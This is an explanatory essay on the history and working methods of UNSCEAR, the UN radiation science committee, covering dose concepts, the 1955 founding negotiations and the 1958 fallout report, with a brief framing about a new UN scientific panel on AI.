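# UNSCEAR: how rival Cold War states jointly assessed radiation, and what that offers AI panels

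## What UNSCEAR does, and the radiation terms needed to follow it

The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR, or "the Committee") is a group of scientists from 31 states who estimate how much ionizing radiation people receive and what harm it does. Ionizing radiation has enough energy to knock electrons off atoms, which can damage living cells. Its sources include X-ray machines, uranium ore, radon gas and the debris of nuclear explosions. The UN General Assembly created the Committee in December 1955. Its first members included three states that were testing nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom) and others that had none, among them India, Japan, Sweden and Egypt. In August 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel on artificial intelligence, another technology over which rival powers compete and whose dangers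 they dispute. The Committee's record is relevant to what the new panel can achieve.

The problem in 1955 was fallout, the radioactive material that returns to the ground after a nuclear explosion or accident. Winds carried it over countries that had no part in the tests. The United States carried out 67 tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, according to Fakti's *UN calls on US to provide more aid to Marshall Islands*, a Bulgarian news report. States that tested weapons held most of the measurements and had a motive to find the danger small. States under the fallout had few measurements of their own and little reason to trust the testers. They needed one account of the harm that neither side could dismiss as the other's propaganda. Such an account does not settle who owes compensation. The US government maintains that it has met all claims from the Marshall Islands, with more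 than $600 million, while the islanders still ask for further compensation and for the archives.

Nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning that the same materials, plants and skills serve civilian and military purposes. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, and the plutonium that builds up in reactor fuel can go into new fuel or into a warhead. The United Nations' overview page *Atomic Energy* counts 417 power reactors in more than 30 countries, and hospitals use radiation to find and treat disease. Of 35 serious accidents at nuclear facilities between 1945 and 2007, 24 happened at sites that worked on weapons or reprocessed fuel for them, according to the UN Information Service's *Backgrounder on UNSCEAR Reports* (2011). An estimate of the harm from radiation therefore bears on weapons, electricity and medicine, and a government with bombs to test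 or reactors to build has a reason to want a low one. The evidence was also open to dispute, because the main harm from small doses is cancer, which appears years later and looks like any other cancer.

### Who sits on the Committee

The Committee began with fifteen member states and now has 31, including Russia and Ukraine, India and Pakistan, and the United States and Iran. Each state appoints a national delegation made up of a scientist, who serves as its representative, and alternates and advisers. This arrangement dates from the negotiations of 1955.

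Delegates often work for their governments. Argentina sends its nuclear regulator, according to *La ARN participó de la 72 sesión anual del UNSCEAR* (2025), on the Spanish-language news site ENULA. Seven members of the Russian delegation, who described the 2025 session in the journal Medical Radiology and Radiation Safety, work at research centres in Chelyabinsk, Obninsk and Moscow. One of these centres belongs to the Kurchatov Institute, where the Soviet atomic project began. So some of the people who judge the hazard are paid by a state with an interest in the answer. The main check on them is that delegates from states with other interests read the same drafts.

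The number of people each state sends varies widely. According to the attendance lists in UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2024), South Korea sent 28 people over the six sessions from 2019 to 2024, China 24, Russia 16, the United States eight and Ukraine one.

Delegations meet for one week a year in Vienna. The 2024 session drew about 180 scientists from 30 of the member states and ten international organizations (UN Information Service, 2024). In 2025, 29 delegations attended. Bodies such as the World Health Organization attend as observers. Sessions are closed to the public and the press, and UNSCEAR announced the 2025 session as by invitation only.

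A small secretariat in Vienna, provided by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), does the work between sessions. The Committee's report for 2024 lists five secretariat staff for that year's session. They organize the meeting, collect data and manage the documents. The Committee answers to the General Assembly, not to UNEP. It reports every year, and the Assembly's Fourth Committee, which handles special political questions, debates the item before the full Assembly votes on a resolution. In the October 2025 debate, the European Union's *EU Statement* (2025) commended UNSCEAR, and on 5 December the UN General Assembly (2025) reaffirmed that UNSCEAR should continue its work.

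### How a report comes about

The Committee's latest worldwide estimate of public exposure to radiation shows the procedure from start to finish. Delegates agreed in 2019 to replace an estimate from 2008, and work began in 2020. A standing group of delegates now helps choose topics by following the literature and assessing candidates, though the full Committee decides. In 2024 the Committee considered three candidates. It judged the effects of radiation on wildlife urgent, and asked the group whether the other two, prenatal exposure and ageing, could fit into a broader review the Committee had already planned.

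The Committee then collected data through its global survey, which relies on national contact persons, who numbered 112 by 2024. By December 2023, 61 states, fewer than a third of the UN's members, had sent figures for the public exposure report. The Committee cannot compel the rest to take part, so it filled what gaps it could from the literature published since 2007 and from eight regional and international organizations.

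The expert group that did the drafting included 57 people from 20 member states, four of whom served as critical reviewers, and four observers from organizations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In the 1990s, the secretariat prepared the working papers, and a small group of consultants appointed by the UN Secretary-General made the first evaluation of the evidence (UNSCEAR, 1994). Many more scientists from the member states now contribute before a draft reaches the annual session.

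Delegations see a report several times before they approve it. In 2022 they supported the method for estimating doses from radioactive discharges, and in 2023 they endorsed the criteria for judging data quality, so no delegation could wait to see the results in 2024 before objecting to the method. Experts substantially revised a parallel report on second primary cancer (a new cancer in someone who has already had one) after delegates commented on it. The Committee also decides what experts should not attempt. In 2024 it accepted that a group working on heart and circulatory disease would not project lifetime risk, because the group had found that its data varied too much to support such projections.

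Delegations approve reports in session. In May 2024 they went through the public exposure report in detail and approved it for publication, subject to agreed modifications. The General Assembly receives a short main text, which for the 2024 session runs to 13 pages before the lists of names. The evidence is in long scientific annexes, which the UN publishes separately. Diplomats can therefore read the conclusions without the data, and in 1994 the Committee reminded the Assembly that its conclusions rest on the annexes. Publication is slow, and the first volume of the full 2024 report, which includes UNSCEAR's *Deliberations of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2025), is dated December 2025, nineteen months after the session.

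### What the Committee may not do

UNSCEAR's mandate covers the levels, effects and risks of radiation. The IAEA's *UNSCEAR*, a short history, recounts that the Committee concentrated on fallout at first. In 1973 the UN General Assembly asked it to consider radiation from all sources. The Committee has never had the power to set dose limits or other standards, and it may not advise states on whether to test weapons. According to the UN Information Service, it also does not deal with nuclear safety or emergency planning.

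Other bodies use UNSCEAR's estimates to develop guidance on radiation protection. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), a non-governmental body, recommends protection principles and dose limits. The IAEA, which also promotes peaceful nuclear uses and inspects nuclear material, issues safety standards.

In practice the boundary is a little blurred. UNSCEAR acknowledges that protection lies outside its mandate, yet it measures exposure in quantities that the ICRP devised for protection, because member states report their data that way. It also comes very close to giving medical advice in its findings on second cancers, where it says that worry about a second cancer should not by itself dissuade patients from radiotherapy. No state had much at stake in that statement, though states would have had more at stake in a comparable one about weapons tests.

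### Measuring a dose

The basic quantity is absorbed dose, the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue. It is measured in grays (Gy), and one gray is one joule per kilogram. A whole-body dose of 4 Gy warms the body by only about a thousandth of a degree Celsius, but it can kill because the radiation damages molecules in cells, above all DNA.

Absorbed dose is an incomplete guide to harm because some kinds of radiation do more damage than others for the same energy. Each kind therefore has a weight, and multiplying the absorbed dose by that weight gives a dose in sieverts (Sv). Alpha particles, which radon and its decay products emit, have twenty times the weight of X-rays or gamma rays, but they penetrate so poorly that they matter only when a person breathes in or swallows the source. A second set of weights accounts for how sensitive different organs are. Applying it gives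 the effective dose, which puts a dose to the lungs alone and a dose to the whole body on the same scale. Most exposures are small enough to measure in millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert. When gamma rays strike the whole body evenly, 1 Gy corresponds to 1 Sv.

Everyone receives some dose from natural sources, including radon that seeps out of rock into houses, cosmic rays from space, and radioactive potassium in food. The Committee now estimates that this natural background averages about 3.0 mSv a year worldwide, up from its earlier estimate of 2.4 mSv. Comparing other doses with background is useful but doesn't prove they are safe, since background radiation may itself cause some cancers.

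### Acute injury and cancer by chance

A large dose within a short time kills so many cells that organs begin to fail. Vomiting, burns and the collapse of blood-cell production follow within hours to weeks, and larger doses cause worse injuries. Doctors rarely dispute the cause. According to the UN Information Service, accidents at nuclear facilities up to 2007, excluding the 1986 Chernobyl accident, killed 32 people through radiation and injured 61 workers badly enough to need medical care. Lost, stolen or abandoned radioactive sources killed 42 members of the public, including children.

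Cancer is different because it can develop from a cell that survives with damaged DNA, which may give rise to a tumour years or decades later. A higher dose makes cancer more likely but not more severe. Fewer people will develop cancer after 50 mSv than after 500 mSv, but those who do will be just as ill. Doctors have no routine test to determine whether radiation caused a particular tumour.

The scale below uses rounded reference values. The three largest are whole-body doses of gamma rays or X-rays received within a short time. The same total dose spread over many years does not produce the acute effects.

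| Dose | Example or meaning | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mSv | One CT scan of the abdomen | Nothing observable in the patient |
| 100 mSv | Upper end of what specialists call a low dose | No acute illness; any added cancer is hard to detect even in a large group |
| 500 mSv | A serious accident | Production of blood cells falls |
| 1,000 mSv (1 Sv) | A serious accident | Nausea and vomiting in some people; a measurable rise in later cancer among survivors |
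| 4,000 mSv (4 Sv) | A potentially fatal accident | About half of those exposed die within two months without treatment |

### Thresholds, straight lines and collective dose

Some radiation effects have a threshold, a dose below which they do not occur. On a graph with dose along the bottom and added harm up the side, the curve for such an effect stays at zero up to the threshold and then rises. The fall in blood-cell production has a threshold of about 500 mSv, and few specialists dispute that acute injuries in general have one.

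For cancer, the usual assumption is the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, in which risk rises in proportion to dose and no dose is entirely safe. In UNSCEAR (1994), the Committee used a risk of 5 per cent per sievert, meaning that a dose of 1 Sv received in small amounts adds five percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer. A single dose of 10 mSv would add 0.05 points, or one chance in 2,000.

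That slope comes mostly from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whom the Life Span Study has followed since 1950. From the data up to 1987, the Committee calculated that 1 Sv adds 11 percentage points to the lifetime risk of death from solid tumours and one point to the risk from leukaemia, 12 in all. But the survivors received their doses in an instant, and the Committee thought low doses do less harm per unit, so it divided the figure by a small factor. A factor of two gives 6 per cent. Other assumptions about how the risk changes with time since exposure gave between 4 and 6 per cent, and the Committee kept its existing round value of 5. The measurements at high doses are strong, but dividing by two and extending the straight line down to zero are both judgements.

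That judgement matters more when many people receive a small dose. Collective dose is the sum of the doses of everyone in a population, measured in person-sieverts. If 100,000 people each receive 10 mSv, their collective dose is 1,000 person-sieverts. At 5 per cent per sievert, the LNT model gives 50 additional deaths from cancer. If radiation causes cancer only above a threshold higher than 10 mSv, there would be no additional deaths.

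Counting cancer deaths would not show which figure is right. In a population of that size, some 20,000 people might die of cancer anyway, and chance alone could easily change that total by 100 or more, even before allowing for differences in smoking or diet. The Committee acknowledged in 1994 that studies of human populations cannot detect statistically significant effects at low doses. Regulators have mostly chosen the straight line, and a draft commentary by the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements notes that dose limits are based on it (NCRP, 2017). Whether they should be is again disputed in American politics, and *The Trump administration's reckless attack on radiation protection will have long-term consequences* (von Hippel, 2026) defends the existing rules.

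## The founding of 1955: fifteen states and their scientists

### Castle Bravo and the Lucky Dragon

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The yield was about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. *Better Dead than Red, or Not?* (Fazzi, 2024) reports that the fallout forced 236 Marshallese and the staff supervising the test to leave. In less than a day the fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and exposed the 23 men on board to extremely high levels of radiation. The chief radioman died a few months later from complications of radiation sickness.

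The fishermen mattered politically because they went home to Japan. American officials controlled the measurements in the Marshall Islands, but not what Japanese doctors found in the crew. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was responsible for the weapons programme, declared in 1954 that the fallout from Bravo was "far below the levels which could be harmful in any way" to people, animals or crops. *Nuclear Risk, Radiation Protection, and International Regulation* (Lindee, Rentetzi and Creager, 2025) treats his statement as the best-known example of a longer campaign of reassurance. The reassurance backfired among scientists, some of whom had worked closely with the AEC and now began to challenge its authority. The AEC attributed their dissent to "emotionalism".

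In early April 1954 Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, proposed a standstill, under which the nuclear powers would stop testing while the UN worked out wider curbs. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing, and the protests spread. In April 1955 the Asian-African Conference in Bandung, Indonesia, supported ending tests of weapons of mass destruction. That July eighteen Nobel laureates appealed to all governments to take steps towards outlawing war. On 2 November 1955 Poland's delegate listed these protests before the General Assembly's First Committee, where states debate disarmament and security. According to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 777th Meeting* (1955), he added that Asian peoples had reacted most strongly because they knew the effects at first hand.

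### A committee the testing powers could accept

By then radiation was on the Assembly's agenda at the request of India and the United States. India wanted to publicize the effects of radiation, including those of test explosions, while the United States wanted to coordinate information about radiation and health. In its supporting memorandum, the United States claimed that, on the data it held, properly safeguarded testing did not threaten human health.

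A scientific study suited both governments. If American officials believed their own data, they could expect an international review to confirm it, and they could keep testing in the meantime. India could expect a review to reveal figures that the testing states had withheld. The Soviet Union, which was publicly calling for an end to tests, could support a study without dropping that demand.

The United States introduced a draft resolution with seven co-sponsors, and delegates argued over how much the new committee should deal with bombs. Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet delegate, wanted the resolution to treat test explosions as the chief danger. Sir Pierson Dixon, for the United Kingdom, saw no reason to distinguish between the effects on people of radiation from bombs and radiation from peaceful uses, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 780th Meeting* (1955). Kuznetsov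 replied that the two sources were as different as a hurricane and a fan.

Dixon had a point about the biology, since a given dose of gamma rays does the same damage whatever its source. But adding all the sources together also made the tests' contribution look small. Two days earlier, Australia's delegate had calculated that over thirty years a person at sea level absorbed about 1.5 roentgens (an older unit of exposure) from cosmic rays and 1 from potassium in the body. Medicine might add 0.5 in a country with good health services. Weapons and reactors had apparently raised the total only slightly, and he saw no cause for alarm so far, though he wanted research to confirm it. Lindee and colleagues note that AEC officials routinely made the same comparison with natural radiation. Krishna Menon, India's delegate, answered that people had adapted to the natural level, so it was the increase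 that might do harm. He also argued that no dose was too small to cause mutations.

The First Committee defeated an amendment on test explosions, proposed by Indonesia and Syria, by 36 votes to 16 with seven abstentions, according to the corrected count in the UN General Assembly's *Effects of Atomic Radiation* (1955). On 7 November, the committee unanimously approved the UN General Assembly's draft resolution, also called *Effects of atomic radiation* (1955).

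### The clauses of resolution 913 (X)

The full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 913 (X) without a vote on 3 December 1955, after a debate recorded in the UN General Assembly's *550th Plenary Meeting* (1955). The resolution has a preamble and seven operative paragraphs.

The Assembly described the subject in the preamble as the effects of ionizing radiation "upon man and his environment". Menon told the plenary that this wording came out of long exchanges and covered plants and animals as well as people. The Assembly also called for the widest distribution of all available scientific data.

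Paragraph 1 names the fifteen member states and has each government designate a scientist, with alternates and consultants. Menon had objected to the words "one scientist". He said that one person could not do the work alone and would end up choosing his own colleagues, whereas governments normally choose everyone in a delegation. Dixon feared that the plural would make the Committee unwieldy. Allowing alternates and consultants met most of Menon's concern, because a government could send a team while keeping one representative.

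Paragraph 2, which sets out the Committee's duties, was the most disputed. The Committee was to receive and assemble radiological information, but only from members of the UN or of its specialized agencies, such as the World Health Organization. This excluded the People's Republic of China, because the government in Taiwan held China's seat. In the plenary, India proposed an amendment to let the Committee use any information "furnished to it", which lost by 28 to 21, with eight abstentions. A matching amendment, to lift the same limit on who would receive the Committee's documents, lost by 30 to 22, with seven abstentions. Kuznetsov backed India, arguing that radiation spreads whether or not a country belongs to the UN. The American delegate, James Wadsworth, said the amendments would reopen political questions that the Assembly had already decided.

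India had also wanted the Committee to collectively evaluate the reports it received. Dixon opposed this because it was extraordinarily difficult to get agreement even among the geneticists of one country. He thought the first task was to gather the facts, and that the Committee could judge for itself how useful each report was. The joint estimates of harm for which the Committee became known go well beyond the sorting of national reports that he described.

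Menon had more success on publication. The sponsors had asked for a yearly report "if appropriate", and they agreed to delete those two words, so the Committee had to report every year. It also had to prepare a summary of its findings, due in 1958, and include areas where more research might be needed.

Paragraphs 3 to 5 cover voluntary help from the Secretary-General, the specialized agencies and anyone else with relevant data. The Assembly "calls upon all concerned" to make their reports available, but a state that keeps its measurements secret faces no penalty. Under paragraph 6 the Secretary-General was to invite Japan, which had not yet joined the UN. Under paragraph 7, which India proposed, the Assembly was to send the Committee the record of its own debates, so the scientists began with a full record of the political dispute.

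The text left out some of what delegates asked for. The Soviet Union wanted the Committee to cover protection against radiation and the treatment of radiation sickness, but Dixon replied that the World Health Organization and the International Labour Office were already dealing with these. The Philippines suggested that the UN set up its own monitoring posts where national measurements left gaps, though it did not press for a vote. It also asked the testing powers to let the Committee watch their explosions, on a reciprocal basis. Without such provisions, the Committee had no say over protection and depended on what governments chose to measure and report, both of which are still true today.

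### The bargain over seats

The sponsors' draft had named eleven members: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Japan, Sweden, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Menon warned of an atomic "oligarchy" and proposed adding Egypt and Mexico. He said he did not wish to suggest that Soviet or American scientists would lack objectivity, but that countries with no commitments in the field might be the best qualified to examine the facts. The Soviet Union proposed adding the People's Republic of China and Romania.

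The United States and Britain wanted to stop at eleven members. Wadsworth argued that a larger committee would be unwieldy. Dixon suggested that members could call on scientists from neighbouring countries, as Sweden might do with the rest of Scandinavia. The twenty Latin American states were not satisfied, since they shared one seat while the countries Ecuador's delegate called Anglo-Saxon had four. They moved to add Argentina, Mexico, Belgium and Egypt.

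This proposal included both countries India had asked for and neither of the two the Soviet Union wanted. Wadsworth said he deeply regretted having to oppose it. But the Latin American states held a third of the sixty votes in the Assembly, and the First Committee accepted the larger membership. The United States did not get the smaller committee it wanted, but it kept communist China out.

| Alignment in 1955 | Had tested a nuclear weapon | Had not tested one |
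|---|---|---|
| United States and its NATO or Pacific allies | United States, United Kingdom | Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Japan |
| Soviet bloc | Soviet Union | Czechoslovakia |
| Latin America | None | Argentina, Brazil, Mexico |
| Outside the alliances | None | Egypt, India, Sweden |

Twelve of the fifteen states had not tested a nuclear weapon, but some of them had a direct stake in the subject. Australia had let Britain test on its territory, and France would test its own bomb in 1960. Japan had experienced the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the fallout that hit the fishing boat Lucky Dragon.

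The United States and its closest allies held seven of the Committee's fifteen seats, and the Soviet bloc held two. The three Latin American members also had a defence pact with Washington. The Western side could have won almost any vote, but a report passed over Soviet and Indian objections would have done little to convince anyone who already doubted the Americans. The Western majority therefore had a reason to seek agreement. Kuznetsov pointed out at the time that without China the Committee would have no information from a very large part of the world. China became a member only in 1986, according to *United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation*, published by Belarus's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

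### Scientists who represent governments

A dispute over travel expenses produced the clearest statement of what a delegate was. The Assembly's budget committee had agreed that the UN should pay for the fifteen scientists' travel and subsistence, at an estimated cost of $43,000. The United States and Britain objected, although the sum was trivial to both. Wadsworth told the plenary that such payments might wrongly suggest that the scientists were advising the Secretary-General or serving in a personal capacity. He said the Committee would be made up of scientists, but it would be "a governmental body", and governments would designate the people on it.

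Each government chose its own scientist, and neither the Assembly nor the Secretary-General could refuse the choice. The resolution contains no rule against instructing a delegate or replacing an uncooperative one. Dixon hoped for eminent scientists respected by their colleagues throughout the world, and that respect was the main protection against a delegate who just repeated his government's position. A scientist who defended a bad number in front of fourteen other delegations would damage his reputation, though how much that restrained him depended on the person.

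The American choice shows how expertise and official interest could go together. The United States sent Shields Warren, a Harvard pathologist who knew the evidence as well as almost anyone, having helped lead the first medical survey of the atomic bomb survivors, which drew on more than 14,000 cases. He had also run the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine. According to Fazzi, the division kept dismissing the long-term effects of radiation exposure while Warren led it. In 1946 he said that the bombs had "no residual effect of any significance" on the survivors. A Secretary-General looking for an independent American might have picked one of the AEC's critics instead.

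There was still a good case for letting governments choose. Brazil's delegate argued that a committee of countries could draw on all of each country's resources, whereas a committee of individuals would have only what each person could contribute. This was a strong argument in 1955 because government laboratories held much of the information about fallout, and an eminent professor with no official standing could not have provided it.

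A government would also find it much harder to dismiss a finding that its own nominee had reviewed and accepted, although the nominee's approval did not oblige it to change its policy. If a panel of independent experts had found fallout more harmful than Washington or Moscow claimed, either government could have dismissed the panel as biased or badly informed.

A weakness of this arrangement is that rival delegations check one another only where their governments' interests differ. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain disagreed about a test ban, but all three had tested weapons and had secrets to keep about them. When these states had the same reason to say little, members such as India, Japan and Sweden, which had fewer data, had to press them to say more.

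### The first sessions

The Committee held its first full session from 14 to 23 March 1956, according to the IAEA. It met at UN headquarters in New York, where Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN Secretary-General, made a statement at the opening. The United Nations' *Scientific Committee on Effects of Atomic Radiation 1st Meeting* (1956), a log of the film shot that day, lists sound footage of Hammarskjöld and silent footage of the delegates around the table. Ray Appleyard, from Britain, became the Committee's first secretary that year.

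The second session opened on 22 October 1956 and was due to last until 2 November. It was closed to outsiders, according to the photograph caption *Second Session of Atomic Radiation Scientific Committee* (1956). Closed meetings make it easier for a delegate to concede a point, because no reporter can write that his country has backed down. But the public also cannot find out whether he was persuaded by evidence or following instructions.

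Because the preamble was worded broadly, the early agenda went well beyond bombs. Delegates were interested in places in India and Brazil with very high natural radiation, the doses patients received from medical X-rays, and the disposal of radioactive waste at sea. This breadth made scientific sense, since nobody could judge the importance of fallout without knowing how much radiation people received from other sources. It also placed the tests among many other sources of exposure, which Kuznetsov had objected to.

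### Impartial facts, reassurance or delay

According to the official account, governments created the Committee because they wanted the facts. The IAEA traces its creation to scientists who warned their governments about fallout. In 2006 Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, called the Committee's reports "impartial, dispassionate and scientific". Lindee and colleagues consider that description hyperbolic.

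Some historians see other motives. *From unscare to UNSCEAR* (Herran, 2013) describes diplomatic strategies and intelligence techniques meant to control the Committee's scientific debate and public image. Soraya Boudia argues that political leaders used the Committee and similar bodies to restore public trust, and that studying the problem put off more radical remedies such as a test ban. Together, Herran and Boudia attribute three purposes to the founders: reassurance, delay and surveillance. The evidence for each differs in strength.

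The debates of 1955 give the official account some support. Sweden, which had no bomb, was among the first to suggest an international study. Dixon said that a gap in scientific knowledge had led to deep-rooted anxiety, and that the facts needed to be established in a field "particularly vulnerable to speculation". The sponsors accepted a compulsory yearly report, which would have been an odd concession if they had wanted to suppress the subject.

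There is even stronger evidence that the United States wanted to reassure the public. It declared testing safe in its memorandum before the study had begun. The AEC was already trying to calm the public, and Charles Dunham, an official of its Division of Biology and Medicine, helped get the resolution passed. Poland's delegate said openly that the United States was seeking to reassure public opinion. The official account could still be true, because a government that sincerely believed fallout was harmless would want both an honest study and a calmer public, and would expect the study to calm people. The two aims would conflict only if the study found more harm than the government expected, and in 1955 nobody knew what it would find.

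It is harder to prove that the sponsors meant to delay a test ban. They did keep every reference to stopping tests out of the resolution, and Brazil's delegate argued for more research before anyone drew conclusions about the effects of radiation. Because the summary was not due until 1958, a government could cite the unfinished study as a reason to wait. But the sponsors said a ban belonged in the UN's Disarmament Commission, where states could keep negotiating while the scientists worked. The votes show that the sponsors separated the science from the ban, but evidence that they set up the study to prevent a ban would have to come from private papers.

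The Soviet Union, like the Western powers, had mixed motives. On 22 November 1955, between the First Committee's vote and the plenary, it tested its first two-stage hydrogen bomb. Eleven days later, Kuznetsov told the Assembly that states should work to end such tests.

The public debates offer the least support for surveillance as a motive. Herran notes that the superpowers first built their networks for monitoring radioactivity as military tools, so data for a health study could also reveal something about a rival's bombs. Yet the United States insisted on a rule excluding measurements from mainland China, which bordered the Soviet Union and would have been a useful place to collect fallout from Soviet tests. Intelligence may have shaped how some states used the Committee, but on this point it mattered less than the dispute over who represented China.

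Reassuring the public is therefore the best documented of the less official motives, though it explains the American position better than the Indian or Swedish one. It also meant the Americans had to accept members whose scientists they could not choose, because a panel made up only of their allies would have calmed nobody in Tokyo or Delhi. Their critics evidently thought such a panel worth having. Poland's delegate supported the American proposal for a committee in the same speech in which he accused the United States of trying to soothe the public.

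## The 1958 report: estimating harm from fallout with and without a threshold

The Committee first met in full session in March 1956. In November 1957 the General Assembly asked it to finish its first comprehensive report as early as possible, and the Committee finished the report, document A/3838, on 13 June 1958. According to the General Assembly, the Secretary-General released it on 10 August. The Assembly's resolution that December described the report as unanimously adopted, but delegates had voted on whether to call for an end to nuclear tests, and three were on the losing side.

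Both blocs contributed data. The Soviet delegation sent figures for strontium fallout on Soviet territory up to the end of 1955 and drafted a chapter. In a debate recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee 1011th Meeting* (1958), the American delegate said the United States had supplied about a fifth of the reports and papers the Committee received and had helped to set up 94 monitoring facilities in 14 countries. Arthur Lall of India pointed out in the same debate that a few countries had provided most of the data, that the data were far too sparse for worldwide averages, and that national figures for strontium-90 in the northern latitudes differed considerably. In 1957 one delegate had put the average deposit at 12.7 millicuries (a measure of radioactivity) per square kilometre by the end of 1956, according to the United Nations record. The Committee's experts assumed a worldwide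 average of only 5 millicuries per square kilometre for the end of 1958.

### Following one year of tests

Along with the report, the Committee released a working paper, *An Approach to a General Method of Computing Doses and Effects* (United Nations, 1958, A/AC.82/INF.3). The secretariat wrote it with a group of the Committee's experts and finished it just before the last session, too late for the delegations to study and accept it. It sets out the steps from an explosion to a case of leukaemia, a cancer of the blood-forming tissue, in enough detail for a reader to repeat the calculation.

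Most of the leukaemia calculation concerns strontium-90. Large hydrogen bombs throw it into the stratosphere, and it comes down over the whole planet for years. In 1957 the Federation of American Scientists described it as the hazard usually expected to become serious first far from the explosion. Strontium behaves chemically like calcium, so the body builds it into bone, where it irradiates the marrow that makes blood cells.

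Nobody could predict how much states would test, so the experts considered two rates. At the lower rate, new tests would keep fallout at its 1958 level. At the higher rate, states would add as much material to the stratosphere each year as they had on average from 1954 to 1958. The steps below follow one year of tests at the higher rate. The experts measured doses in rems, converted here at 10 mSv to the rem.

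1. A year of tests puts 4.25 millicuries of strontium-90 into the stratosphere for each square kilometre of the Earth's surface.
2. About a tenth of what is up there comes down each year. Some of it decays before landing, so four-fifths reaches the ground, or 3.4 millicuries per square kilometre.
3. Most people live in latitudes where fallout is heavier than average. The experts doubled the figure to allow for this, which gives 6.8.
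4. An atom of strontium-90 lasts 40 years on average. Multiplying 6.8 by 40 gives 272, the total contamination summed over all later years.
5. Plants take up strontium from the soil, and people eat it. If their calcium comes from milk, each millicurie per square kilometre adds 0.15 units of strontium-90 to newly formed bone (one unit is a trillionth of a curie per gram of calcium). If their calcium comes from rice, it adds 0.9.
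6. One unit in the bone gives the marrow 0.006 mSv a year. The experts then halved the result, because bone takes up and loses strontium at different rates over a lifetime.

The dose is 272 × 0.15 × 0.006 × 0.5, or about 0.12 mSv, for milk drinkers and about 0.73 mSv for rice eaters. The experts called this total a dose commitment, meaning the average person's dose from that year's tests, added up over all the years to come. Nobody can reduce it much once the material is in the stratosphere.

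Diet changes the result sixfold, while the rate of descent matters much less. Scientists' estimates of that rate ranged from 7 to 20 per cent a year, but across that range the share reaching the ground varies only from about 74 to 89 per cent. Cows pass on a smaller share of the strontium they eat than of the calcium, so milk contains less strontium relative to calcium than grass does. The figures for rice came from Japan, where many soils are short of calcium and crops take up more strontium in its place.

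The report gave higher doses than the working paper. It estimated that weapons already exploded would give the marrow 1.6 mSv over seventy years on a milk diet and 9.6 mSv on a rice diet, according to extracts reprinted by AALCO, an organization of Asian and African states that advises on international law. The working paper's figures were 0.83 and 5 mSv. The report's method treated all the calcium in a person's skeleton as if it had come from recently contaminated food. The working paper described this as an obvious overestimate.

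### Leukaemia on two assumptions

To turn a dose into cases, the experts assumed that 10 mSv to the marrow would cause 1.5 extra cases of leukaemia a year per million people for fifteen years, or about 23 per million in all. They assumed a world population of three billion. One year of tests at the higher rate would therefore cause about 820 cases over all later years if everyone lived on a milk diet, or 4,920 if everyone lived on a rice diet. At the lower rate, the figures are 365 and 2,190.

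The evidence for that slope came from people who had received far larger doses. Britain's Medical Research Council, in a report that AALCO also reprinted, counted 91 proven and 14 suspected cases of leukaemia among bomb survivors living in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, compared with an expected 25. It also found 38 cases among some 13,000 to 14,000 patients treated with X-rays for a disease of the spine, about ten times the normal number. The Council thought too little was known about leukaemia after long exposure to small doses to draw any reliable conclusion. The fifteen-year duration of risk was also an assumption, and if the risk lasted for the rest of a person's life, the number of cases would be 2.3 times higher.

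The experts also considered the possibility that radiation causes leukaemia only above a threshold dose. If risk instead rises in a straight line with dose, the number of cases can be calculated from the collective dose. With a threshold, it depends on whether any one person's dose from all sources exceeds that level. The experts therefore calculated the highest average marrow dose that people born in any one year would receive from strontium-90 over a seventy-year life. The table gives the results for the higher rate of testing.

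| Tests stop at the end of | Milk diet (mSv) | Rice diet (mSv) |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 0.83 | 5 |
| 1968 | 2.35 | 14.2 |
| 1978 | 3.75 | 22.5 |
| 1988 | 4.95 | 30 |
| Never | 11.3 | 67.6 |

On the evidence available, the threshold could be anywhere between zero and 4,000 mSv. If it were near the top of that range, worldwide fallout would cause no leukaemia. But the figures in the table are averages, and the most exposed marrow cells might receive about ten times as much. If testing never stopped, those cells in a rice eater might receive nearly 700 mSv, which would exceed a threshold of 500 mSv. The experts gave no number of cases for the threshold assumption, because they did not know the threshold and so could not say how many people would exceed it. They said only that there would be far fewer cases than people over the threshold.

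A delegate who believed that small doses were harmless and one who believed that every dose did harm could both accept estimates made with and without a threshold. They had to agree on roughly how much strontium-90 was falling, how much of it reached the bone and what each assumption implied, but not on which assumption was true. Neither could have proved the other wrong in 1958.

Western scientists also disagreed with each other, so the dispute did not simply follow Cold War lines. W. M. Court Brown and Richard Doll, the British researchers who had studied the X-ray patients, proposed a straight line without a threshold as a working hypothesis, although their own government was testing bombs. Austin Brues, an American radiobiologist, argued in the journal Science in September 1958 that the data made a straight line less likely than other shapes. If the Committee had insisted on one answer,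 it would have had to settle a dispute among specialists before reporting to the Assembly, and it had been told to hurry.

### Genetic harm

The report was firmer about inherited damage. It accepted that mutations increase in direct proportion to the dose people receive before they have children, even at very low doses. This was unwelcome to any state testing nuclear weapons, because it meant that even a little fallout would do some harm.

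The size of the harm was very uncertain. The Committee estimated that it would take between 100 and 1,000 mSv per generation to double the natural rate of mutation. About 4 per cent of children were born with hereditary disorders, but the Committee could attribute only about a quarter of these cases largely to single genes. A rise in mutations would therefore make somewhere between a quarter and all of these disorders more common. Combining the two ranges, the Committee estimated that a dose of 10 mSv to a million people would cause between 43 and 1,710 serious genetic effects in later generations.

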